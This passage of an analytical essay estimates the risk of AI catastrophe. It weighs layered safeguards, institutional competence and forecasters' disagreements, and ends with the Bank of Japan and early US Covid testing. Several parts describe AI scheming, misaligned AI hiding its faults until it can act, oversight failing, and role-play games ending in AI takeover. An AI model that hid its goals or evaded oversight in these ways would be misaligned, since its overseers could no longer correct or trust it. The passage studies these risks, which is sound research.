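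Oversight relies on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and has to work for thousands of years. Small risks add up over that time. An independent one-in-a-thousand risk of failure each year gives a 95 percent chance of at least one failure over 3,000 years. Developers would also be tempted to accept slightly less control in exchange for much more power.

To turn these doubts into a p(doom), Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed, and then multiply the chances of failure. They give five sets of numbers as examples.

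| Chance that the layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

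They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of working, which gives a p(doom) between 32 and 81 percent. (They print 24 percent instead of 32, apparently a slip.) None of these people reaches 90 percent. With four layers, that would require an average failure chance above 97 percent per layer. Near-certain doom therefore requires all four layers to be almost certain to fail, which is a much stronger claim than that each faces serious difficulties.

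Correlation makes the layers less reassuring, but correlation alone does not produce near-certainty. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the layers "structurally independent", but later say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. A ban, alignment and oversight all depend partly on human competence, while a technical plateau depends mostly on nature. If the moderate optimist's last three layers share the cause of failure in the two-world model, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25 percent to about 8.6 percent.

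The argument about oversight raises the opposite problem, because humanity has to survive every year in a long series. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example that applies here, though he was criticising an optimist. If someone gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, the chance that everyone dies during that century is 63 percent. But if humanity had lived safely with such machines until 2092, it would probably have learned how, so the risk in 2093 should be much lower than 1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues say that small risks accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated", and argue that new abilities will keep creating new dangers. How quickly the risks accumulate depends on how often that happens.

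### Safeguards with a common cause of failure

Engineers who design power stations and aircraft have long studied how backups fail together. Suppose each of a plant's two cooling pumps fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in 10,000 times. But if a fault in a shared power cable causes one in ten of each pump's failures, both fail about once in 1,000 times. Analysts therefore examine what the backups share, such as a power supply, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew, as well as how reliable each one is.

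The same question applies to the institutions meant to prevent an AI disaster. Engineers can estimate shared failures from maintenance records, but no comparable record exists for institutions facing superhuman AI. The table is a judgement about how two causes, commercial pressure and dependence on company information, could defeat four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Commercial pressure | Dependence on company information |
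|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers who enforce a limit may lose customers to a rival | Managers know only what their own staff test for and report |
| Outside auditors | A company can hire a more lenient auditor | The company decides which systems and records an auditor sees |
| Regulators | Firms lobby, and officials fear driving an industry abroad | Officials rely on company reports and on experts from the industry |
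| Treaties | Each government fears that its rivals will gain by cheating | Inspectors can also track chips, which gives them evidence from outside the companies |

Commercial pressure appears in every row, and military and political rivalry adds to it for treaties. The information problem is a little less general. Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals to monitor the scarce chips that large AI models need. Inspectors could then detect a large training run from the hardware, even if the company running it didn't disclose it. A regulator with the power to inspect data centres would also rely less on what companies disclose.

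A common cause can make it much more likely that every protection fails at once. If four protections each fail half the time, independently of one another, all four fail together 6.25 percent of the time. But if intense competition has a 30 percent chance of disabling all of them at once, and each still fails half the time overall, all four fail together about 30 percent of the time. Adding a fifth protection with the same weakness would lower that figure by less than half a percentage point, while adding one that also fails half the time but is unaffected by competition would lower it to about 15 percent. If these numbers are anywhere near right, another auditor paid by the companies adds much less protection than a source of information that the companies do not control.

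Also, not all four of these protections are safeguards in the full sense. A company's policy restrains only that company, and a national regulator restrains only companies within its reach. If any one of several developers could cause the disaster, each developer's caution is a gate, and only a treaty or another worldwide arrangement could stop them all. Counting company policies, auditors and regulators as separate layers therefore makes the world look safer than it is, unless rivals abroad are far behind.

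A common cause could also make all four protections work better at once. A frightening accident might make customers demand caution, strengthen regulators and lead governments to negotiate. Soares expects such shocks to be wasted, but the possibility of a common cause doesn't by itself support that expectation.

### How an optimist reaches 2.6 percent

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk of disaster in five stages, which Harms quotes in a rebuttal. He gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gives a 70 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them safe enough, and otherwise a 70 percent chance that better methods solve alignment. If those methods fail too, he gives a 60 percent chance that people shut the systems down after near-misses. He also gives a 20 percent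 chance that a superintelligence could not kill or disempower everyone even if nobody stopped it. Disaster requires all five protections to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. This figure covers extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI, with no fixed deadline. He gives a separate 8 percent to misuse.

Harms accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated the charge and answered that each of his probabilities already assumes the earlier stages have failed. Harms replies that this is easier to say than to do. For example, the blogger expects better methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the behaviour they want. But that stage of the argument assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed.

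Harms objects most strongly to the 60 percent chance of a shutdown. He points out that the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must band together and win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance, all five happen about a third of the time. This calculation uses the blogger's own method, which is biased towards small numbers, and lowering the shutdown estimate to a third only raises the total from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. Harms is more persuasive when he argues that the estimate should take the earlier failures into account. By this stage, developers have built superintelligence and failed to align it, so this is probably a careless world that is less likely than average to organise a worldwide ban.

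Removing the shutdown stage raises the estimate to 6.5 percent. The 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence also includes the possibility of a global ban, and removing the full 10 percent as well raises the estimate to 7.2 percent. The blogger's confidence that society will stop the machines therefore lowers his estimate by a factor of less than three, while the two alignment stages lower it by a factor of eleven.

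But the second of those alignment stages depends on people too. As Harms notes, researchers must find the better methods in time, and developers must use them in every system that matters, even if they lose ground to a competitor. If institutions fail at all three points, with no ban, no shutdown and no adoption of better methods, the blogger's remaining numbers give a 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent, chance of doom. So even someone who fully accepts the inadequacy premise can put the chance of doom far below near-certainty if they agree with him that ordinary training will probably produce a safe enough AI. Without that assumption, the figure rises to 80 percent.

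## How much of a high estimate rests on institutions rather than technical difficulty?

Finding out how much a high estimate depends on institutions first requires separating what people do from how hard the technical problem is.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the technical difficulty of alignment from a civilization's ability to handle it. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme (behave well while secretly pursuing its own goals) and how much performance a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. People are uncertain about these facts and cannot change them. A civilization's "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles it would survive, which depends much more on what people do.

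A civilization can survive in two ways. In Carlsmith's terms, it achieves "victory" if it gains the main benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control, and "costly non-failure" if it keeps control by giving up some of those benefits. A society that never builds superintelligence therefore counts as competent enough to survive, however little it knows about alignment.

Because nobody knows which problem profile humanity faces, an overall estimate has to cover all of them. Carlsmith multiplies the chance of facing each profile by the chance of avoiding failure on it, and adds up the results. The same rule works for failure:

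P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure, given that profile)

The table applies the rule to three problem profiles, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Problem | Chance of facing it | Risk with poor institutions | Risk with better institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Middling | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Hard | 40% | 99% | 90% |
| **Overall** | | **74%** | **46%** |

Better institutions lower the total probability of doom by 27 percentage points, and 22 of those points come from the case where alignment is moderately hard. They make less difference in the other two cases, because the risk is already low if alignment is easy, and the better institutions still fail nine times out of ten if it is very hard. The quality of institutions therefore affects the estimate most for people who think alignment is difficult but achievable.

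The rule also limits how far pessimism about institutions alone can raise the estimate. Suppose poor institutions would always fail if alignment isn't easy, and would fail 10 percent of the time if it is. Doom is then more than 90 percent likely only if the chance that alignment is easy is below about 11 percent. So someone who is nearly certain of doom must also be fairly sure that alignment isn't easy, however little she thinks of governments and companies.

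### What competence consists of

In Carlsmith's model, each AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three things help. Safety progress extends the range, for instance by improving methods of shaping an AI's motives or limiting the harm it can do. Risk evaluation, such as testing for dangerous abilities, helps the developer see where the range ends. Capability restraint means slowing or stopping development when the frontier would otherwise pass that point.

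He compares the task to exploring a dark cave coated with toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch to find it with, and they must be able to stand still until the slime has melted. Any of these three can fail even if the others work. A company with excellent tests may learn that its next system is dangerous and build it anyway because a rival is close behind, and a government willing to call a halt may not know when to do so.

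Safety progress is technical work, but Carlsmith counts it as part of competence because people decide how much of it to do. This makes it harder to attribute part of a p(doom) to institutions. Suppose researchers run out of time before they can align a superhuman AI. Two observers who agree on every fact could still explain the failure differently, one blaming the difficulty of the problem and the other blaming the companies that allowed only two years for it.

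Carlsmith also uses a broader category, "backdrop capacity", for how well a society functions, including its government, science and public debate. It influences the other three factors, sometimes indirectly. Many of the examples in *Inadequate Equilibria*, such as the hospitals that could not supply fish oil, are evidence about backdrop capacity. They are weaker evidence about capability restraint, since a country that runs its hospitals badly may still be able to close a data centre.

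Competition can weaken all of this, but developers also share published research, testing methods and laws, so improving any of these can make many developers safer at once.

Under some problem profiles, even extreme competence would probably not be enough. Carlsmith imagines an algorithm that lets everyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, in a world where any such machine could easily take over. Guarding against this scenario might require a highly coercive world government, so he advises against making protection from it the main goal. Still, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and it troubles him that so many approaches to alignment seem to accept that everyone dies if it is.

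### Estimates for different levels of effort

A few researchers have estimated the risk separately for different levels of societal effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels, the last called Plan E. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What it provides for safety |
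|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years of extensive safety work and slow, controlled AI progress |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months, spent on misalignment |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

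Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, so on his view the level of effort can change the risk by a factor of almost eleven. Someone who shared his view of the technical problem, and was certain that almost nobody would work on it, would put the risk at 75 percent. To get above 90 percent, they would have to believe the problem is harder than Greenblatt thinks it is. The chance of extinction is lower still, because people might survive a takeover.

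The 68-point difference between Plan A and Plan E isn't quite the effect of cooperation, because a world that adopts Plan A probably differs from ours in other ways. Its governments may be generally more competent, in which case cooperation would explain only part of the lower risk. Or a frightening accident may have driven them to cooperate, which would suggest that the problem is harder than average in that world. In that case a treaty might do more good in today's world than the comparison implies.

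Greenblatt's figures are still guesses, but because he ties them to levels of effort, readers can see which assumptions change the answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the research group AI Futures Project, has made a similar comparison. In the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each can verify that the other is complying. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. The scenario is also called Plan A, but it is a separate proposal from Greenblatt's. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. He likened this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. In highlights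 of the interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote him as saying it is "more likely than not under current conditions" that "our AIs will turn on us".

The two figures describe different outcomes, so one cannot simply subtract the first from the second. A total catastrophe might happen without any AI turning on people, for example if countries went to war over who controls the technology. But if AIs turning on people would always count as a total catastrophe, the chance that they do so under the slowdown is at most 15 percent, and the slowdown would cut that risk by at least 35 percentage points.

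Kokotajlo's faith in a slowdown depends on technical judgements about what researchers could do in that time. He thinks three months would be far too short, because a misaligned AI may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, developers may have to stop and restart training several times, and safe methods may need more computing power. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years.

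On this view, the decade is valuable mainly if developers can first build trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability. Someone who doubts they can will expect much less from the same treaty. Kokotajlo's plan partly allows for this by letting the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so that the extra time can make up for slower research.

His group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, most of them starting a few months before AI research becomes fully automated. The players representing governments and companies usually raced one another, encouraged the AIs to improve themselves and gave them more and more control. The ending often depended on whether the player representing the AIs decided that they were aligned after all. If they were, people kept control of them. If alignment would have taken extra work, the game often ended in an AI takeover. In one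 game, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably could not align the next generation, and the players acting as chief executives told them to go faster.

These games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave, since the players were acting out a situation that Kokotajlo's group had designed. They are more useful as an illustration of Carlsmith's rule, because similar carelessness led to survival or takeover depending on the problem profile one player had chosen.

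### Why there is no single institutional share

No single percentage of a person's p(doom) can be attributed to institutions if bad institutions do more damage when alignment is hard. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows one person's estimates of the chance of doom for each combination of alignment difficulty and institutional quality.

| | Poor institutions | Good institutions |
|---|---|---|
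| **Hard problem** | 97% | 40% |
| **Easy problem** | 20% | 2% |

Going from the worst combination to the best lowers the risk by 95 percentage points, from 97 to 2 percent. If institutions improve first, the risk falls from 97 to 40 percent, so institutions account for 57 points, or 60 percent of the reduction. If the problem becomes easier first, the risk falls from 97 to 20 percent, and better institutions then remove only 18 points, or 19 percent of the reduction. The share attributed to institutions therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the four estimates stay the same.

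The two orders give different results because a hard problem and poor institutions together add more than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the best combination, poor institutions alone add 18 points and a hard problem alone adds 38. Together they add 95, which is 39 more than that sum. The table gives no basis for attributing those 39 points to one cause or the other.

One could average the two orders and give institutions 37.5 of the 95 points. Someone who thought the hard and easy problems equally likely would also expect better institutions to lower the risk by 37.5 points. Someone sure the problem was hard would expect a reduction of 57 points, and someone sure it was easy would expect 18. Since people can improve institutions but cannot change how hard the problem is, these expected reductions are more useful for deciding what to do than any share of the total.

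In this example, a near-certain estimate of doom requires both premises. The risk is 40 percent if the problem is hard but institutions are good, and 20 percent if the problem is easy but institutions are poor. The person must also be very confident in both premises. If she is 90 percent sure that the problem is hard and, independently, 90 percent sure that institutions are poor, her p(doom) is 84 percent. She needs to be about 95 percent sure of each for it to pass 90 percent.

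A pessimist might reject the 40 percent in the upper right corner and hold that doom would still be 92 percent likely with a hard problem and good institutions. Near-certainty would then need hardly any assumption about institutions. Asking someone for her p(doom) under good institutions is therefore better than asking for a percentage share if the aim is to find out how much she relies on the inadequacy premise. She would also have to say what good institutions do, since trying very hard to align an AI is quite different from declining to build it.

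### What Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a competent civilization

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a p(doom) for a competent civilization, but they have described what one would do. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, both think humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather find ways to make people smarter, for instance by copying human brains into software, and leave alignment to those smarter people. As Carlsmith understands the strategy, a worldwide pause comes first, because the enhancement could take a long time.

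So they expect little from a civilization that tries to align superhuman AI now, however diligently it works. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier remark that many competent worlds would die anyway. It also fits *The Problem*, in which MIRI's research scientists predict that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. That forecast does not cover a civilization that declines to build such an AI, or waits until it understands alignment far better.

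For a pessimist of this kind, the value of good institutions depends almost entirely on what they do. Suppose, for illustration, that her p(doom) is 97 percent with today's institutions, 95 percent if careful companies and governments attempt alignment this decade, and 10 percent if governments impose a lasting halt. Better research and safer companies would then lower her estimate by 2 percentage points, and the halt would lower it by 87. She could truthfully say that her pessimism is mainly about machines or that it is mainly about people, because she thinks people cannot solve the technical problem in time and will not impose the halt that could save them.

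This helps explain why MIRI's members can be very pessimistic about alignment research and still campaign for a treaty. It also means that evidence of better safety work at AI companies should barely change their estimates, while evidence that governments could enforce a halt should change them a great deal. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks even a few months of serious work at one company can be worthwhile, and he recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

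A civilization that refused to build superintelligence would still face some risk. Kokotajlo objects to shutting down all AI development mainly because he thinks the shutdown probably wouldn't last, and progress would resume at full speed when it collapsed. He also worries about a secret project, which open projects could stay ahead of under his plan but not under a complete ban. If a halt had an independent 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse within 30 years would be 45 percent. Collapse need not mean doom, since governments might restore the halt, but a p(doom) for this civilization has to include an estimate of how long its restraint would last. Kokotajlo admits that he may be wrong about which agreement is more stable, and says he might support a shutdown if it proved more feasible than his plan.

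Carlsmith also doubts that enhanced humans would be safe. He argues that people are fairly safe to live alongside today largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that history gives little reason to expect people to behave well when they have a good chance of seizing total power. Human motives might therefore be easier to trust than an AI's but still be unsafe in a mind with superhuman abilities. If he is right, a civilization could follow MIRI's plan faithfully and still fail at the last step.

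### What divides forecasters

People with very different estimates might disagree about the technology, about society's response, or about both. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find out why they disagree. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their dispute, among 22 people in spring 2023. The 11 in the concerned group were all specialists in relevant fields, and gave a 20 percent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and gave a 0.12 percent chance.

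Exchanging arguments did little to bring the groups together. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that ignorance of the other side's case could not explain the dispute, because the participants saw a lot of new information and opposing opinion and barely changed their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

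The study's headline results don't show how much of the gap comes from different expectations about society's response. The two forecasts make it unlikely that this is the only cause, because sceptics who agreed with the concerned group about everything else would have to expect society to prevent more than 99 percent of the catastrophes that the concerned group foresees. Many of the sceptics probably also doubt that AI will become powerful enough, or misaligned enough, to cause such a catastrophe this century.

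Even if their expectations were known precisely, the share due to institutions would depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose the concerned group adopted the sceptics' greater faith in society, and its estimate fell from 20 percent to 2 percent. That would explain 18 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the groups, or about 90 percent of the gap. But 2 percent is still about 17 times the sceptics' estimate, so a large disagreement about the technology would remain.

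A later study could avoid this ambiguity by asking each forecaster for several estimates instead of one. Forecasters could give the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies behave as they do now, if companies spend several years on safety before building a superhuman AI, and if governments prevent anyone from building it for fifty years. They would also estimate how likely each response is. If two forecasters gave the same answers to the first three questions, any difference in their p(doom) would come from their forecasts of what society will do.

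## Can outsiders tell when an institution is failing?

Anyone who confidently predicts that governments and companies will mishandle AI is claiming to be good at judging institutions from the outside. Yudkowsky illustrates this skill with one of his own judgements, about Japan's central bank. Other people can check that judgement against Japanese economic data.

### The Bank of Japan

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky recalls writing a report that needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy grows. He left Japan out because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged". He thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars in inflation-adjusted growth.

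A friend, whom Yudkowsky calls John, asked how he could know this. Japan also had an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain the slump. John had also caught Yudkowsky in mistakes. Yudkowsky had endorsed a theory of obesity that he now considers badly wrong, and had lost money to John by underestimating how fast AI would improve.

Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, relied on economics bloggers, notably Scott Sumner, whose argument he could follow, and he had seen some of them make correct predictions. He also had an explanation for why the error could last. The bank's governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, and investors who notice the mistake have already allowed for it in the price of Japanese shares, so nobody can profit by correcting it.

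Less than a month after the exchange with John, the bank began to change course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and under pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. According to the economist David Andolfatto's *The failure to inflate Japan* (2016), the government and the bank jointly announced a 2 percent inflation target on 22 January 2013, and on 4 April the bank explained that it would pursue the target by creating money to buy securities on an unusually large scale. Yudkowsky wrote that real growth of 2.3 percent followed immediately, whereas output had previously been trending downward. He concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy far below its capacity.

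In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan with official data. Real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett could see no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Japan did not have substantial, sustained inflation until at least 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, almost certainly because of a rise in sales tax. Barnett objects that Yudkowsky repeatedly used the case as one of his two main examples of knowing better than the experts. He does not think the bank was wrong to print more money.

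Sumner replied that the new policy probably did raise real output for a time, though he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Share prices had risen and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the previous boom. Growth in the working-age population had also slowed sharply, so a steady growth rate might still reflect an improvement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Another reader argued that the bank never loosened policy enough to raise inflation, which would mean that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's view. Barnett answered that if tight money had been costing Japan trillions, even a partial remedy should have had a noticeable effect.

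Yudkowsky may well have been right that the bank was creating too little money, but the growth figures do not confirm it in the way he claimed. He seems to have understood the economic theory well. A post at Econlib (2017) called his imaginary dialogue with a central banker probably the best introduction to that school of thought on any blog. His mistake was about published figures, and it led him to count an unclear result as a success for his own judgement.

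Even a clear success would be limited evidence of foresight. Yudkowsky was diagnosing a policy already in force, which Nobel laureates had also criticised. Forecasting what happens with AI means predicting how institutions will behave in a situation they have never faced. He also acknowledged a selection problem, because governments are most likely to try his most conventional proposals. One reader of the chapter gave the example of someone who makes 50 proposals, of which governments adopt 10 and 8 work. That record looks impressive, but 30 of the 40 untried proposals might have been obviously foolish to any expert.

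### When to defer

John's challenge resembles a position that Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology, although John rejects it. On this view, people who disagree with experts or with the majority should usually assume they are wrong. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes, recommended adopting the average opinion of humanity on most issues unless there are good reasons not to. A common argument for modesty is that disagreement looks the same from both sides. If the Bank of Japan's policy seems foolish to you, your criticism may seem equally foolish to the people who run it, so you can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right.

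In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argues for a strong form of modesty, in which people should usually give more weight to an idealised consensus of knowledgeable people than to their own convictions, because individual judgement is prone to bias and overconfidence. He also distinguishes the probability someone gives a claim on her own judgement, say 80 percent, from the probability she gives it after taking other people's views into account, say 60 percent. Lewis recommends publishing the first figure, because it helps others combine independent opinions, and acting on the second. A published p(doom) could be either, and readers often cannot tell which.

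Yudkowsky recommends deferring to institutions selectively. He defers completely to the stock market on the short-term prices of heavily traded shares, because traders get quick feedback and can make a fortune by correcting an error. The Bank of Japan's governors have no such incentive, so he sees no reason to assume that they are right. He thinks people should ask what an institution's members gain by being right, and that agonising about their own arrogance does not help them answer that question.

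He took the same approach to his wife's severe winter depression. Standard light boxes had failed, but a stay in sunny Chile had helped, so he put up 130 bright bulbs at home without first deciding whether doctors would have thought of it. The bulbs cost about $600, and over the next two winters she no longer had crippling symptoms. One patient's recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, but the trial was inexpensive and he could repeat it. There is no similarly easy way to test whether governments would stop a superhuman AI.

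The Bank of Japan case does little to settle the argument about modesty, because expert opinion was divided. A modest person who consulted the wider economics profession, rather than the bank alone, might have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion. Modesty makes more difference to near-certain doom, which few experts accept. Suppose a pessimist's own estimate of doom is 99 percent, and she averages it with 14.4 percent, the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. With equal weights, the result is about 57 percent. To stay above 90 percent, she has to give her own estimate about nine-tenths of the weight.

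Yudkowsky could reply that the researchers' average estimate deserves little weight because their employers do not pay them to estimate the danger accurately. That is a reasonable use of his method, but it applies to pessimists too. They get no quick feedback on their p(doom) either, and nobody can get rich by correcting it. The method may therefore justify ignoring the consensus without showing that the person who ignores it is right.

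Readers who cannot judge the arguments themselves must also decide how far to trust Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises the habit of deferring to him, but its author later wrote that a second version should either drop its overall claim about how much people should defer or defend that claim more explicitly.

The early months of Covid-19 provide better evidence for trusting outsiders. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regrets not listening more in January and February 2020 to people who seemed to have good judgement, whether or not they were epidemiologists. He became more confident that he could recognise such people. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* recalls that many people predicted a slow and incoherent government response. But people remember correct warnings better than false alarms about earlier outbreaks,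 so these recollections don't show how often such outsiders are right.

### Ranking countries before a pandemic

A fairer test uses predictions written down in advance for every case. The 2019 Global Health Security Index came close, because it scored nearly every country on its readiness for an outbreak a few months before Covid-19 appeared. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* explains that researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then scored each country out of 100. The average was 40.2. The United States came first, followed by the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

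If the scores had measured readiness well, countries with higher scores should have detected the virus sooner and lost fewer people. *The global health security index and joint external evaluation score for health preparedness* found that the scores were not correlated with either detection time or deaths per million. In raw totals, most recorded deaths were in countries with higher scores.

Part of the explanation is that a country with few laboratories and poor death records misses many of its Covid-19 deaths, so being unprepared can make its results look better. Age matters too, because the virus was far more dangerous to old people, and the rich countries near the top of the index have older populations. The index also measured what a country was able to do, which its leaders might not do.

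Some studies found the relation the index's makers had expected. Durmuş (2022) compared 180 countries and found that those with higher scores had lower case fatality rates, meaning that a smaller share of people with confirmed infections died. But this measure favours countries that test widely. A country with ten deaths and 200 detected cases has a rate of 5 percent. If it had tested more people and found 1,000 cases, its rate would be 1 percent with the same number of deaths.

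A later study in *BMJ Global Health* tried to correct for both underreporting and age. It linked better preparation to lower mortality, according to a GHS Index announcement. The index's makers have an obvious interest in this result, but the corrections are sensible, and the raw death counts were a poor test. According to the same announcement, Iceland, Australia and New Zealand scored especially well on "risk environment", one of the index's categories, and had some of the lowest death rates. All three are islands, though, which made it easier to close their borders.

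The index was more successful with its general warning that no country was fully prepared. Pessimists about AI might reasonably say that this is the kind of judgement they need, since they expect every government to fall short and have no need to rank them. But a p(doom) above 90 percent also requires a forecast that the shortfall will be fatal. The warning did not predict how many people would die, and a country can be less than fully prepared and still lose very few people.

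### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky also has a much simpler forecasting rule, which he calls the law of continued failure. Under this rule, forecasters should expect an institution that has failed badly at a task to fail at it again, even after a disaster has exposed the failure. He reasons that an institution able to learn the right lesson from the disaster would usually have been able to avoid the mistake.

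Soares cites the law in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He argues that governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even after Covid-19, so they will not coordinate on AI, where much more money is at stake. One commenter replied that a government can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one because it is "big and diverse and crazy", and suggested perhaps a 10 percent chance of sane behaviour on AI. Another listed dangers that governments had acted on, including the Y2K computer bug. A defender of Soares answered that handling AI is much harder than anything governments have achieved. If so, the main reason to expect failure is the difficulty of the task, and the law adds little to the argument.

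The law assumes that failure comes from a lasting lack of competence. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment that suggests another possible cause. Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10 percent of the time. The two groups were equally able to recognise smoke. If an institution fails for a similar reason, a change in its circumstances could quickly change its behaviour.

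The Bank of Japan is a useful test because its policy did change. If Yudkowsky was right that the policy was a serious failure, someone applying his law in 2012 would have expected it to continue, but an election and a new governor changed it within months. The bank then missed its inflation target for most of the next nine years. The law was therefore wrong about whether the bank would adopt a new policy, but roughly right about whether it would succeed in raising inflation. The law also fits American hospitals poorly, since they reduced their infection rates after years of neglecting simple precautions.

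The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI. A government could abruptly reverse its policy and still choose a measure too weak to prevent disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity is not prepared to take "full advantage" of alarming events, which leaves room for a partial response.

How far the law supports near-certainty also depends on how much time remains. Suppose an institution has a 5 percent chance of reforming each year. A forecaster who predicts another year of failure will be right 95 percent of the time, but the chance of reform within 20 years is 64 percent. If superhuman AI is five years away, the chance of reform before then is 23 percent. Continued failure over those five years is more than 90 percent likely only if the yearly chance of reform is about 2 percent or less. The yearly chance is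 also unlikely to stay constant, since an election or a disaster can raise it suddenly, as the 2012 election did in Japan.

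## What does the response to Covid-19 show?

When Soares argued that the world is incompetent, his first example was the American government's response to Covid-19. He accused it of banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. But these charges concern one government, mostly in the first few months of the pandemic. Their value as evidence depends on whether they are accurate, what that government did next, and how other countries responded.

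### Three charges against the American government

In February 2020 an American laboratory needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it could use its own coronavirus test. On 4 February the FDA authorised a test developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. According to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, the CDC sent the test to 115 laboratories, and within days many reported that it did not work properly. An FDA official later blamed contamination during manufacturing. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, and the FDA authorised no other test until 29 February.

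Laboratories could apply to use their own tests, so "ban" is too strong a word. But many didn't know this, and developers struggled to get the patient samples needed to show that a test worked. The United States therefore spent 25 days with a single authorised test that few public laboratories could use. The FDA had assumed that dozens were using it, and first learned otherwise from the news. The HHS Office of Inspector General also noted that no single federal body oversees all the organisations involved in emergency testing. As in Yudkowsky's examples, the knowledge existed but did not reach the people making decisions.

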